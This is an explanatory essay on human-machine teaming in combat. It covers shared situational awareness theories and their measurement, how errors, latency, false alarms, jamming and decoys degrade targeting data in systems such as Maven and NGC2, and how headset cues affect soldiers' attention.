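# Human-machine teaming in combat: real-time data for soldiers and the limits of shared situational awareness

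## What does it mean for soldiers and machines to share situational awareness?

In military use, human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and software that depend on each other's output. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) list four elements of such a team: the human, the machine, their interaction, and the interface through which they interact. The machine may be a drone or a ground robot, but in the great majority of cases, they write, it is an algorithm with no physical form. These algorithms include decision-support systems, which sort data, flag possible targets or recommend actions to a human who decides. Among other benefits, advocates expect these systems to improve situational awareness, which in everyday speech means knowing what is going on.

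Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use the term "shared situational awareness" more strictly, as a hypothetical case shows. A small drone films a vehicle at the edge of a wood. Recognition software labels it an armoured personnel carrier and opens a track, a running record of the object's position, movement and presumed identity. Within seconds the same red symbol appears on three people's displays: a platoon leader whose soldiers are 900 metres from the wood, a fire-support officer who arranges artillery and air strikes for the company, and a commander at a headquarters 60 kilometres away. They now have a common operational picture, a single display of friendly forces, enemy forces and terrain that several units can see. But the displays do not show how well the three understand what they are looking at, or whether they understand it in the same way.

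### Three levels of awareness

The dominant model comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, whose *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) treats awareness as a state of knowledge with three levels. The platoon leader reaches level 1, perception, when he notices the symbol and reads its position and type. At level 2, comprehension, he relates it to his goal and understands that the vehicle covers the road his platoon has to cross. At level 3, projection, he estimates what will happen next, for example that the vehicle will reach the bridge before his soldiers do. He can stare at the symbol for a full minute without getting past level 1. Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical limits, because a person under fire has little of either to spare.

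Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a study for the US Air Force, drew a design rule from this. Aircrew need to know where they are relative to their base or target and how far their fuel will take them. A computer can work out both and show them directly, whereas a latitude and longitude are of little use to the crew. Software can therefore take over some of the user's comprehension and projection, as well as perception. But which information is relevant depends on the user's goals, and these change from minute to minute. A pilot evading a missile may stop attending to his height above the terrain and fly into the ground, and a display that showed only what he needed to evade the missile would not warn him.

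### Team awareness, shared awareness and the common picture

The three people who see the red symbol have different jobs. The platoon leader wants to know whether the vehicle's gun can reach his position. The fire-support officer needs exact coordinates, the distance to the nearest friendly soldiers and the name of a battery that is free to fire. The commander wants to know whether the vehicle is alone or leads a column.

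Endsley defines team awareness as the degree to which each member has the situational awareness that his or her own job requires. The team's level is that of the member who falls furthest short. Suppose the platoon leader has just sent a patrol towards the wood, and the fire-support officer, who is about to call for artillery, has not heard of it. Team awareness is then poor, however well informed the platoon leader is.

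Shared situational awareness is narrower than team situational awareness. Endsley and Jones define it as the degree to which team members have the same understanding of the information their jobs have in common. Here that information is the vehicle's position, whether it is hostile, where the friendly troops are and whether a strike is coming. Team members need not share the rest, and Endsley and Jones warn that sharing every detail of every job would only create noise. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research for the US military, keeps the definitions of both terms and recommends displays that fit each role, with filters that let a user call up a colleague's view when it matters.

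A common operational picture may help a team develop either kind of awareness, but people still have to understand what is on the screen. The same words and symbols can also mean different things to different people. Endsley and Jones point out that "engage" means one thing in the US Navy and another in the US Air Force. They also cite an experiment in which Adelman and colleagues gave Patriot air-defence officers the same information in different sequences. The officers' decisions to engage differed by as much as a factor of five.

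Endsley and Jones distinguish four states for any item of information that two people need: both are right, one is right and the other wrong, both are wrong in different ways, or both are wrong in the same way. They consider the last the most dangerous because there is no disagreement to alert anyone, and a cockpit crew may persist in its mistake until something external, such as a terrain alarm, interrupts. In the scene at the wood, one classifier feeds all three displays. If the vehicle is actually a farmer's lorry, the platoon leader, the fire-support officer and the commander all start from the same mistake, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

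### Awareness as a property of the whole system

Endsley places awareness strictly in the human mind. In *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Neville Stanton and a group of British researchers argue instead that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools (Stanton, Stewart et al., 2006). Its members need compatible knowledge, they argue, but each may know quite different things.

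In their example, a fire crew's hand-held gas analyser detects a toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The fire-fighter carrying it reads the meter, concludes that he is at risk and decides to leave. The incident commander, outside, sees him pause in the doorway, concludes that the gas endangers the whole crew and changes to a defensive plan. The commander never sees the reading, and each of the three has different information. The crew still gets out because each passes on enough for the next to act, and because the crew knows roughly who will have which information.

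The two sides agree that not everyone needs to know everything, but they disagree about the items that several people do have in common. Endsley and Jones hold that if two people understand such an item differently, at least one of them is wrong. Stanton and colleagues answer that people with different purposes will, and should, understand the same item differently. A platoon leader sees the vehicle as a gun that covers his road, while the fire-support officer sees it as one of several requests for a limited supply of shells. Endsley could reply that the shared portion consists only of where the vehicle is and whose it is, so both readings fall outside it. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as shared, but it still affects how analysts assess a team. An analyst who follows Endsley checks whether two people's answers agree, while one who follows Stanton checks whether the right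 knowledge got to the right place in time.

The British group tried out its method in a Royal Navy shore-based simulator of a Type 23 frigate's operations room. Observers sat behind the officers, listened to their radio circuits and noted gestures and handwritten messages. They then used an interview with an expert to draw up a network of 64 "knowledge objects", such as threat, range and intent. The researchers treated the twelve objects with five or more links to others as the core. Five of the twelve were active while the crew identified targets, and ten while it engaged them. Intelligence mattered only in planning, while the enemy's intent mattered in five of the seven phases. *Distributed situation awareness*, a study of the crew of an E-3D radar aircraft in simulated air battles, found a similar movement of knowledge between crew members from phase to phase. Both studies are descriptive.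 The frigate researchers mapped who needed to know what, and left for later work whether changing the network would make a crew faster or less prone to error.

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley attributes her critics' objections to misreadings of her model. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, who are among those critics, later took a more conciliatory position in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, concluding that no single theory is best. Endsley's model suits stable, scripted work by individuals, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, while the distributed model suits large systems in which the situation and the roles keep changing. A targeting network looks more like one of these large systems, although the person who approves a strike still has to understand it alone.

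### How researchers measure it

Endsley's own measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While an operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions drawn from the operator's job, such as where the enemy vehicles are, which of them threatens the operator most and where it will be in two minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. If two team members answer the same questions at the same freeze, their answers also show which of the four states of shared awareness they are in.

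SAGAT requires pausing the task to question the operator, which rules out combat and most field exercises. The pause is disruptive, and the questions may teach the operator what to look for next time. SAGAT also relies on memory, so an operator who knows exactly where on the screen to find a vehicle's speed, and therefore never memorises it, scores lower. The experimenter must also decide in advance which facts count, which is difficult in a task where nobody can say beforehand what the operator needs to know.

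The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which R. M. Taylor developed with aircrew around 1990, asks people to rate themselves after the task. In its full version they give ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation on their attention (D), four the attention they had available (S) and three their understanding (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S).

An operator with totals of 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply scores 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. SART needs few resources and works in the field. But people cannot rate what they failed to notice, and they tend to remember a mission more favourably if it ended well. An operator who confidently misidentified the lorry could score the same 21 as one who got it right. Endsley and Jones consider poor awareness with high confidence the worst condition for an individual, and self-rating is poorly suited to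 detecting it. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of objective and subjective measures is listed by her firm, SA Technologies, as *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*.

Armed forces have no standard method for measuring situational awareness when they test equipment. Around 2000, analysts at CNA, a US research organisation, found no generally accepted objective measure for individuals or groups, and little evidence on how shared awareness develops in a dispersed team. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that armed forces commonly require new systems to maintain or improve situational awareness, but that their testers still have no single way to quantify it.

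A trial that shows better situational awareness does not by itself show that decisions improved. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, but that count does not show how many other studies looked for a link and found none. Stanton, Salmon and Walker accept that the concept is useful but note that people sometimes perform well with poor awareness and badly with good awareness.

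### Where software enters the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, or kill chain, is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Nurkin and Siegel think software could help find, fix and track targets, identify and rank them, and recommend a weapon. The cycle runs as follows for the vehicle at the wood.

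| Step | What happens | What a decision-support system can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The drone's camera picks up a possible target. | It flags the vehicle in the video. |
| Fix | The staff establish where and what the vehicle is. | It computes coordinates and proposes a label. |
| Track | The drone crew keep the vehicle under observation. | It updates the track and merges reports from other sensors. |
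| Target | The commander decides whether to strike, and with what. | It ranks the vehicle against other targets and recommends a weapon. |
| Engage | A battery fires on a human order. | It passes the target data to the battery. |
| Assess | The staff judge the damage and whether to strike again. | It sorts the new images for the staff to examine. |

The decision to strike comes in the fourth step. By then, software may have detected the vehicle in the video, labelled it and added it to a list. The commander would then get his perception, and much of his comprehension, from the system he is supposed to check. In the frigate's operations room, people did most of the equivalent work. Sailors called picture compilers identified and classified contacts, their supervisors checked the picture, and two warfare officers assessed the threats and allocated weapons. An officer with doubts about a contact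 could ask the person who had classified it.

### Tool or teammate

Analysts disagree about whether software that does a picture compiler's job should be called a teammate. The National Academies work from the expectation that AI will function "as a teammate as opposed to simply a tool" and would anticipate what people need, provide back-up and report its own progress. The committee reasons that the machine would need a model of the task, of its human partner and of its own limits to do this. It uses "self-awareness" to mean only that a system can monitor its own performance, not that it is conscious. Peter Layton goes further in *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. He argues that people and AI in such teams think collectively, and that these teams are "truly new actors" in war.

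Software does not fully meet the usual definition of a team. Endsley and Jones, following Salas and colleagues, define a team as two or more people with assigned roles who depend on each other and work towards a common goal that they value. Software can have a role and people can depend on it, but it values nothing, and Layton himself describes machine learning as unconcerned with what its task is. On Endsley's view it has no awareness to share either. Stanton and colleagues do attribute awareness to a gas analyser, but only in the sense that it holds relevant information. They also mention interviews in which people used the same terms, such as confidence, respect and commitment, for their trust in machines and in colleagues. This is evidence about how people treat machines, and it gives some reason for caution with the word "team". A soldier who hears "teammate" may expect the software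 to notice when the mission has changed or to warn when something looks wrong, and it will do so only if somebody built it to. "Human-machine team" is a useful name for the division of labour, provided nobody infers from it that the machine understands the mission.

### The promise of the networked force

The hope that a network would give everyone the same understanding predates current software. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition produced a new air tasking order, the plan that assigns aircraft to missions, every 72 hours, while earlier cycles had taken weeks. Endsley and Jones describe how the US services then planned to go further by having dispersed units exchange information in real time and adjust without waiting for a central plan.

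David Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein gave the idea its best-known form in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999). They expected that connecting a force's sensors, commanders and weapons would let its units share information and so develop shared awareness. Units could then coordinate among themselves ("self-synchronisation"), and commanders could decide faster than the enemy. Much of the current case for AI in command posts repeats this argument, with software added to handle more data than people can read.

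The weak point is the step from information to awareness. Endsley and Jones had written two years earlier that a large network of sensors, computers and people would not achieve the goal by itself, and they already had some experimental evidence. Wellens had studied fire-rescue and police teams that handled emergencies together, and found that audio and two-way television gave them no better awareness or performance than text messages or no link at all. He then repeated the exercise with teams that each combined a human with an automated component. This time a richer link increased communication between the teams and made the distant team more aware of how the emergency was developing, but the team that originally had the information became less aware of it. The result is decades old and comes from an emergency exercise rather than combat, but it is one case in which a richer link between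 human-machine teams did not improve awareness on both sides.

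## How does data reach a soldier, and where does it go wrong?

The red symbol that a soldier sees at the edge of the wood is the result of eight operations. A sensor records the scene, and a classifier, a program that recognises objects in images, finds the vehicle in it. Other software merges the reports into a track, gives the track an identity, compares it with stored intelligence, ranks it against other targets, recommends a response and draws the result on a screen, tablet or headset. Each operation has its typical error, and often passes on its result without the uncertainty attached to it.

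### From the camera to the display

A target usually fills only a small part of a military camera's image. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as its director, told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80% of the view of a camera at passport control, while the object NGA has to identify from space fills about 0.02%. In an image of a million pixels, that is 200 pixels, or a patch of roughly 14 by 14. Cloud, leaves or a camouflage net may hide even those, and then the sensor misses the object. On the map, the location of a missed vehicle looks the same as empty ground.

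The classifier has learned from labelled images to draw a box round an object and attach a label and a score, such as "armoured personnel carrier, 0.81". It may miss a real carrier or put that label on a farmer's lorry. Both errors become more likely when the scene differs from the training images. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, and operators do not always notice when performance drops. Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme for finding targets, seems to have had the same problem in Ukraine. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, Maven's algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

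Tracking software then assigns each new report to an existing track or opens a new one. A simple version predicts where the vehicle should be now, draws a circle around that point and accepts any report that falls inside. Suppose a ground radar places the armoured vehicle 150 metres from where the drone placed it, because both sensors are slightly off. If the circle's radius is 100 metres, the software opens a second track and the platoon leader sees two vehicles where there is one. With a radius of 200 metres, he correctly sees one. But if the lorry is driving 150 metres behind, the software may merge it into the same track, and the hostile label may end up on the lorry. A related error occurs when a headquarters hears about the drone's sighting by radio and enters it again, so that one sighting appears to come from two sources.

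Identifying a target takes more detail than detecting it. Shelby Pierson, a former head of analysis at NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that analysts often need only "tank" or "truck", but a strike may require them to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90. Labelled images of that quality are hard to obtain and go out of date as the enemy modifies its vehicles. Even correctly identifying the type doesn't show which side a vehicle belongs to, since Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72.

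When the system compares the track with stored intelligence, the image may be seconds old and the record ten years old. The school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in 2026 was inside a naval compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

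Errors in ranking and recommendation mostly come from wrong or outdated inputs. A lorry mislabelled as a missile launcher will outrank a real armoured vehicle. A battery that has fired most of its ammunition since reporting it an hour ago may still top the list of available weapons.

The display is the last point at which information is lost. A designer may turn the confidence score of 0.81 into a plain red symbol because soldiers need to read the map at a glance. A vehicle with a score of 0.55 then looks the same as one with 0.98. Pierson finds little doctrine on how staff should handle confidence scores, or on how an error in one product carries over into the next. She sees this as one reason organisations fall back on checking everything by hand.

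Small error rates compound along such a chain. If each of the eight operations were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody caught any mistakes, the symbol would be right in every respect only 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Real errors are not independent and analysts catch some of them, so the calculation is only an illustration.

### A symbol that is 90 seconds old

Even a correct symbol shows a vehicle's past position. The distance between a moving vehicle and its symbol is the vehicle's speed multiplied by the latency, the time between an event and its appearance on the display. At 40 km/h, a vehicle is 1 kilometre from where the camera saw it after 90 seconds. The platoon leader's soldiers are 900 metres from the wood, so the vehicle could already have reached them by the time its symbol appears.

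A 90-second delay in updating a soldier's map might consist of 10 seconds for the video link, 20 in a queue for the classifier, 40 for an analyst to confirm the detection and 20 for the map to refresh. If a vehicle was moving at about 40 km/h and nobody knows which way it went, the search area is by then a circle of about 3 square kilometres. Software can move the symbol forward along the last known heading, which helps as long as the vehicle keeps going. If the driver stopped under some trees after 30 seconds, the symbol is now 670 metres beyond him and looks more current than it is. The same delay hardly matters for a parked vehicle or a depot.

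Latency differs between displays. If the commander's map is 10 seconds old and the platoon leader's is 90 seconds old, a vehicle moving at about 40 km/h appears in places almost 900 metres apart on the two maps, and they may discuss it over the radio as though it were two vehicles.

Armed forces have reported large time savings, but not all of these figures measure the age of the picture. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that NGA's latency had improved by 80% in a year, referring to unclassified work and to how quickly the models process images. In the example above, an 80% cut in the classifier's queue would save 16 of the 90 seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported him as saying that Maven had helped one unit's targeting cell get from sensing to engagement in minutes instead of hours during an exercise. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), a US officer at an exercise in Morocco said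 that one decision took three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A faster decision leaves less time for the situation to change, but the staff can still start from an old image.

Delay also depends on how many people use the system. In August 2024, according to Executive Gov, Whitworth said Maven had begun to slow because the number of users had risen while its computing power had stayed at the 2017 level. He later said NGA had bought enough computing power to keep up. The load would presumably be heaviest in a large battle, when outdated information does the most harm.

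### Why most alerts can be false

A classifier can perform well in tests and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are missile launchers, and the classifier finds 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. It flags 18 launchers, misses two, and flags 49 of the other 980 vehicles. Only 18 of its 67 alerts, or about 27%, are right. A commander who knows only that the classifier finds 90% of launchers might expect nearly every alert to be right.

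If *p* is the share of launchers among the vehicles, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The result depends heavily on *p*, which is a fact about the area and not about the software.

| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | False-alarm rate | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
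|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 2 | 5% | about 2 | about 50 | 3% |

The same program is therefore fairly reliable beside a missile base and nearly useless on farmland. Its alerts also become less accurate as a campaign succeeds. Once the force has destroyed 18 of the 20 launchers, only about one alert in thirty is right, even though the program hasn't changed.

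A second look helps a great deal if it is independent. If another type of sensor with the same error rates examines the 67 flagged vehicles, it confirms about 16 launchers and wrongly confirms two or three other vehicles, so 87% of the remaining alerts are right. However, requiring both sensors to agree means missing about four launchers instead of two. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looks for several overlapping sources before he accepts an identification. But the calculation fails if the same thing fools both sensors, as a good decoy may, or if the second report is a copy of the first.

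An analyst who spends 20 seconds checking each of the 67 boxes needs about 22 minutes, and a launcher may have left by then. A staff that wants fewer false alarms may therefore have to accept older information.

### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, displays the results of Maven's image recognition together with many other feeds. The software company Palantir is its prime integrator. Manson told Tech Policy Press that every US combatant command now uses the system. NATO's own version became fully operational on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced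 "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the system. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Such sources can include drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. Staff used to collect this data from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimates that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

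The classifier's detections appear as yellow boxes on live images, and users confirm or reject them. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early case from the summer of 2020, when a program at a base in North Carolina scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

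In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of the current platform, a user selects a detected target and the software proposes and ranks nearby aircraft or weapons. The user can compare these by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike in the same program and watch the effect through the sensors. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. But its evidence consists of demonstrations, interviews and Palantir's own documentation, which show what the software can do but not how often it errs.

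The newest layer uses large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to answer questions and write. They run in Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask in plain English about what the sensors have found. A former NGA technology chief told Manson that the models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting, analysts also gave the models data from satellite and drone images, and the models helped them identify possible targets and draft one-page reports for their superiors.

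A written answer can hide the errors described above more thoroughly than a map can. A sentence such as "three launchers are moving north" includes no score, no time of observation and no sign that two of the three may be one vehicle, unless the developers make the program include them. Probasco and colleagues worry instead that the available tools cover too many tasks for anyone to test properly, and that their conversational style encourages soldiers to treat the program as a companion and use it for tasks nobody has validated.

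The model behind this layer changed in 2026. Until then it was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for ending the use of its products. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because several of its prompts and workflows depended on Claude. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the label in September. In October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, although several people said Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran.

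Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that replacing Claude in Maven had no operational impact, but his company sells the system (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The Pentagon has contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, but these do not establish which model Maven now uses. Two language models can give different answers to the same question about the same data, so tests with Claude are weak evidence of how its successor performs.

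### Where the 60% figure comes from

An officer of the 18th Airborne Corps told Manson that the corps's soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven closer to 60%, or less than 30% in snow. Manson reported these figures in her magazine article *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which Bloomberg published at the end of February 2024. Writers on military AI often cite the 60% figure as Maven's accuracy for objects in general, but it is one officer's estimate for one type of vehicle. The models are also now about three years old, since Manson told Tech Policy Press that she had visited the corps and seen an unclassified demonstration in about 2023.

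It is also incomplete. It appears to give the share of tanks that the software identifies correctly, but not how many lorries the software mistakes for tanks. Without the second number, nobody can work out how many of Maven's alerts were right.

No comparable newer percentage appears to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for Maven. According to MeriTalk, NGA has introduced formal criteria for evaluating models and a standard "model card", and has accredited two models, one of them from Maven. CSIS writes that performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, which is plausible given the progress of image recognition. Pierson calls the technology mature and blames institutions for slow adoption. Her case is strong for detecting change over wide areas and for following ships or vehicles, but her remarks on the T-72 and the T-90 suggest that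 identifying targets for a strike is harder. To judge how well the technology does that, outsiders would need detection and false-alarm rates by type of vehicle, terrain and weather.

### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army is building a second system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to take data further down, to levels from the corps to the individual soldier. It is meant to replace separate programs for artillery, supplies and airspace. Smith (2026) lists its four layers in *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*. The transport layer carries the data by radio, satellite or other links, and the infrastructure layer is the hardware and computing. The data layer holds the information in a form that every program can read, and the application layer contains the programs soldiers use.

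The U.S. Army's *Two Divisions team on NGC2 transformation* (2026) describes how target data travelled from sensor to gun in a 25th Infantry Division exercise in Hawaii. Different sensors sent the data to the shared data layer, and a new artillery program retrieved it. Soldiers in the fire direction centre then used it to calculate the firing data, which they passed to the guns. A sergeant major of the divisional artillery said that the process was "taking out the element of human error", because machines pass on the data and nobody has to type it in. This removes typing errors, but a person who copies coordinates by hand has a chance to notice that they lie in a village, and a direct link also passes on a wrong coordinate faster. The Army's account gives no error rates for either method.

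In July 2026 the Army tested NGC2 at division scale in the California desert. Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, reports a ten-day event with some 10,000 participants and 90 technologies. Officials declared the system ready for wider use, but Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division had tested the full prototype, called it "functional but not optimized". Smith reports a plan to equip all 11 divisions, two or three a year. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that by September the corps was receiving a basic version and was the first unit to replace an older network with it under a consolidated process. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, reports that the commander in charge of fielding has since said the schedule depends on resources.

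Soldiers can trust a shared data layer only if its access controls work. In a memo of September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, rated an early version of the prototype "very high risk". According to the memo, any authorised user could open all applications and data regardless of clearance, and the Army could neither see what users were doing nor verify that the software was secure. An intruder could have read the positions of friendly units, and the Army might not have been able to trace who had altered a track. When the memo became public that October, Army officials said they had already mitigated the problems, and Anduril, the company that led the prototype, called the memo an outdated snapshot. The Army was buying the system and Anduril was building it, so their assurances do not amount to an independent test.

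Getting the software to forward units is a separate problem, because a program that needs a distant server is of little use to a platoon with a weak radio link. *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (Tucker, 2026) presents a pilot programme in the Pacific as a model for bringing advanced tools "all the way to the edge", meaning to the units closest to the fighting. Many Army units are also not organised to use more data, according to *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026).

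### Jamming, deception and lost connections

The errors described so far have all been accidental, but an enemy will try to cause more. Ukraine is the best place to see the effects, although most of the figures come from the combatants or from researchers who depend on them for access.

Jamming overwhelms a radio or satellite signal with noise. A jammed drone stops sending video or loses its way, but its last detections may stay on the map, which then goes out of date without looking any different. *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 RUSI study by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, reported that Russia had about one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, and estimated that Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month. Jamming did not cause all of these losses, but each one removed a possible source of data for soldiers' maps.

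False position signals are harder to notice, because the equipment appears to work. If a reconnaissance drone computes its own position 2 kilometres too far east, the positions it reports for vehicles will be wrong by the same amount. Staff can detect the error by comparing the video with the terrain or with another sensor, but only if they have a reason to check. Ukraine uses such signals against Russian attack drones. On one night in November 2024, its air force counted 188 drones and lost track of about half of them, probably because of electronic warfare, while five flew off towards Belarus. The defence may have worked well, but nobody saw what happened to dozens of the drones.

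A decoy can cause a false identification even when the sensor works and the classifier is right about the shape. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers. Russian drone crews mistook them for real launchers and passed on their positions, and within a few weeks Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them, according to Ukrainian officials. A classifier trained on pictures of real launchers could make the same mistake on every copy in the field, which would raise the false-alarm rate in the earlier calculation well above 5%.

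When a connection fails completely, units lose their shared picture of the battlefield and are left with separate local ones. Ukrainian units depend heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, for drone video and for Delta, their shared battlefield map. On 24 July 2025, a software fault at SpaceX interrupted Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front. Units flew missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Russia did not cause the outage, but the effect on the units was much the same as if Russia had disrupted the service.

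A unit without a network still has its own eyes, voice radios, paper maps and any drone it controls over a direct radio link. If its computers hold a local copy of the map and a classifier that runs without a server, it can keep detecting nearby vehicles, but it no longer learns what lies beyond the range of its own sensors. NGC2 offers several routes for data, including satellite links, private 5G networks and ground radio links, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. Having several routes helps if one fails, but it helps less if the enemy jams several at once or the unit has to stay silent to avoid giving away its position.

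A last error can occur when the connection returns. Queued reports all arrive together, and software that sorts them by arrival time may let a sighting from 14:02 overwrite one from 14:15. The platoon leader would then see the vehicle jump back to the wood where it was at 14:02. To prevent this, every report must include the time of the observation, and the display must show that time to the soldier.

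## What do screens and headsets do to a soldier's attention?

The platoon leader is not watching the woods while he reads the symbol on his display. Suppose he carries the map on a tablet strapped to his chest and looks down for 3 seconds out of every 15, and an enemy soldier needs 2 seconds to run across a gap in the trees. If the soldier starts running at a random moment, the platoon leader will miss the whole run about 7% of the time (1/15) and at least part of it about a third of the time (5/15). A commander reading a screen in a moving vehicle has the same problem, and the screen also shakes.

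Each glance at the map also takes some effort, because the soldier has to find his own position on it and then find the right stretch of tree line again. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, call this "information access effort". Designers of head-mounted displays try to reduce it by drawing symbols on a transparent screen in front of the eyes, so that he can keep his head up. But he can face the tree line and still attend only to the symbols.

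### Clutter

Symbols in front of the eyes can hide part of the scene or compete with it for attention. To measure these effects, Warden and colleagues gave 54 psychology students a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's commercial augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view. The headset showed them a landscape photograph and a schematic map of the kind a soldier might use, with an average of 4, 15 or 22 icons. The map appeared either on top of the photograph or beside it, and the students answered questions that each required attention to only the map or only the photograph.

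Overall accuracy was similar in both layouts, but the overlay made questions about the landscape harder to answer. The researchers attribute this to a biological tendency to prioritize whatever is closer to the body. If they are right, a soldier would tend to focus on the map at the expense of the landscape. More clutter in either image made answers slower and less accurate.

The students were seated and in no danger, and the "landscape" was a photograph shown in the headset. When the map was beside the photograph, their centres were only about 24 degrees apart, so looking from one to the other took a much smaller movement than looking down at a chest-mounted tablet. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of overlaying a map on the view than about the benefit of keeping one's head up.

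### Attentional tunnelling

A display can also direct a soldier's attention with a cue, such as an arrow or a box around a suspected vehicle. The soldier may then overlook things the software has not marked, an effect researchers call attentional tunnelling.

Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and colleagues ran the best-known military experiments on how displays affect attention, published from 1999 onwards. Participants searched for targets hidden in simulated terrain, and a display cued some of the targets. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device. Participants did not expect it, although the researchers had told them that reporting it took precedence over everything else. The cues helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the device. People also detected expected targets more often than unexpected ones regardless of priority, so telling them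 that the device mattered most did not solve the problem.

Participants noticed the unexpected device more often with world-referenced cues than with screen-referenced ones. A screen-referenced cue stays in the same place on the display, like an arrow in the centre that means "turn left". A world-referenced cue appears to sit on the target and stays there as the head turns, perhaps leading the eye into the terrain. In a second experiment, using a hand-held display further reduced how often participants missed the unexpected device. Across the series, however, cues on a head-mounted display helped people find the cued target more than similar cues on a display they had to look down at. Designers may therefore have to choose between a display that helps soldiers find marked targets faster and one that helps them miss fewer unmarked targets.

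An average detection rate can conceal this trade-off. In an invented example, a patrol passes 50 enemy vehicles and two roadside bombs in a month, and its software marks only vehicles. If the cues raise the share of vehicles the patrol finds from 70% to 90%, it finds ten more. If they also lower the share of bombs it spots from 60% to 45%, it misses about one more bomb every three months. The overall detection rate rises from 70% to 88%, although the patrol may well be worse off. Testers of a cueing system therefore have to count unmarked dangers separately.

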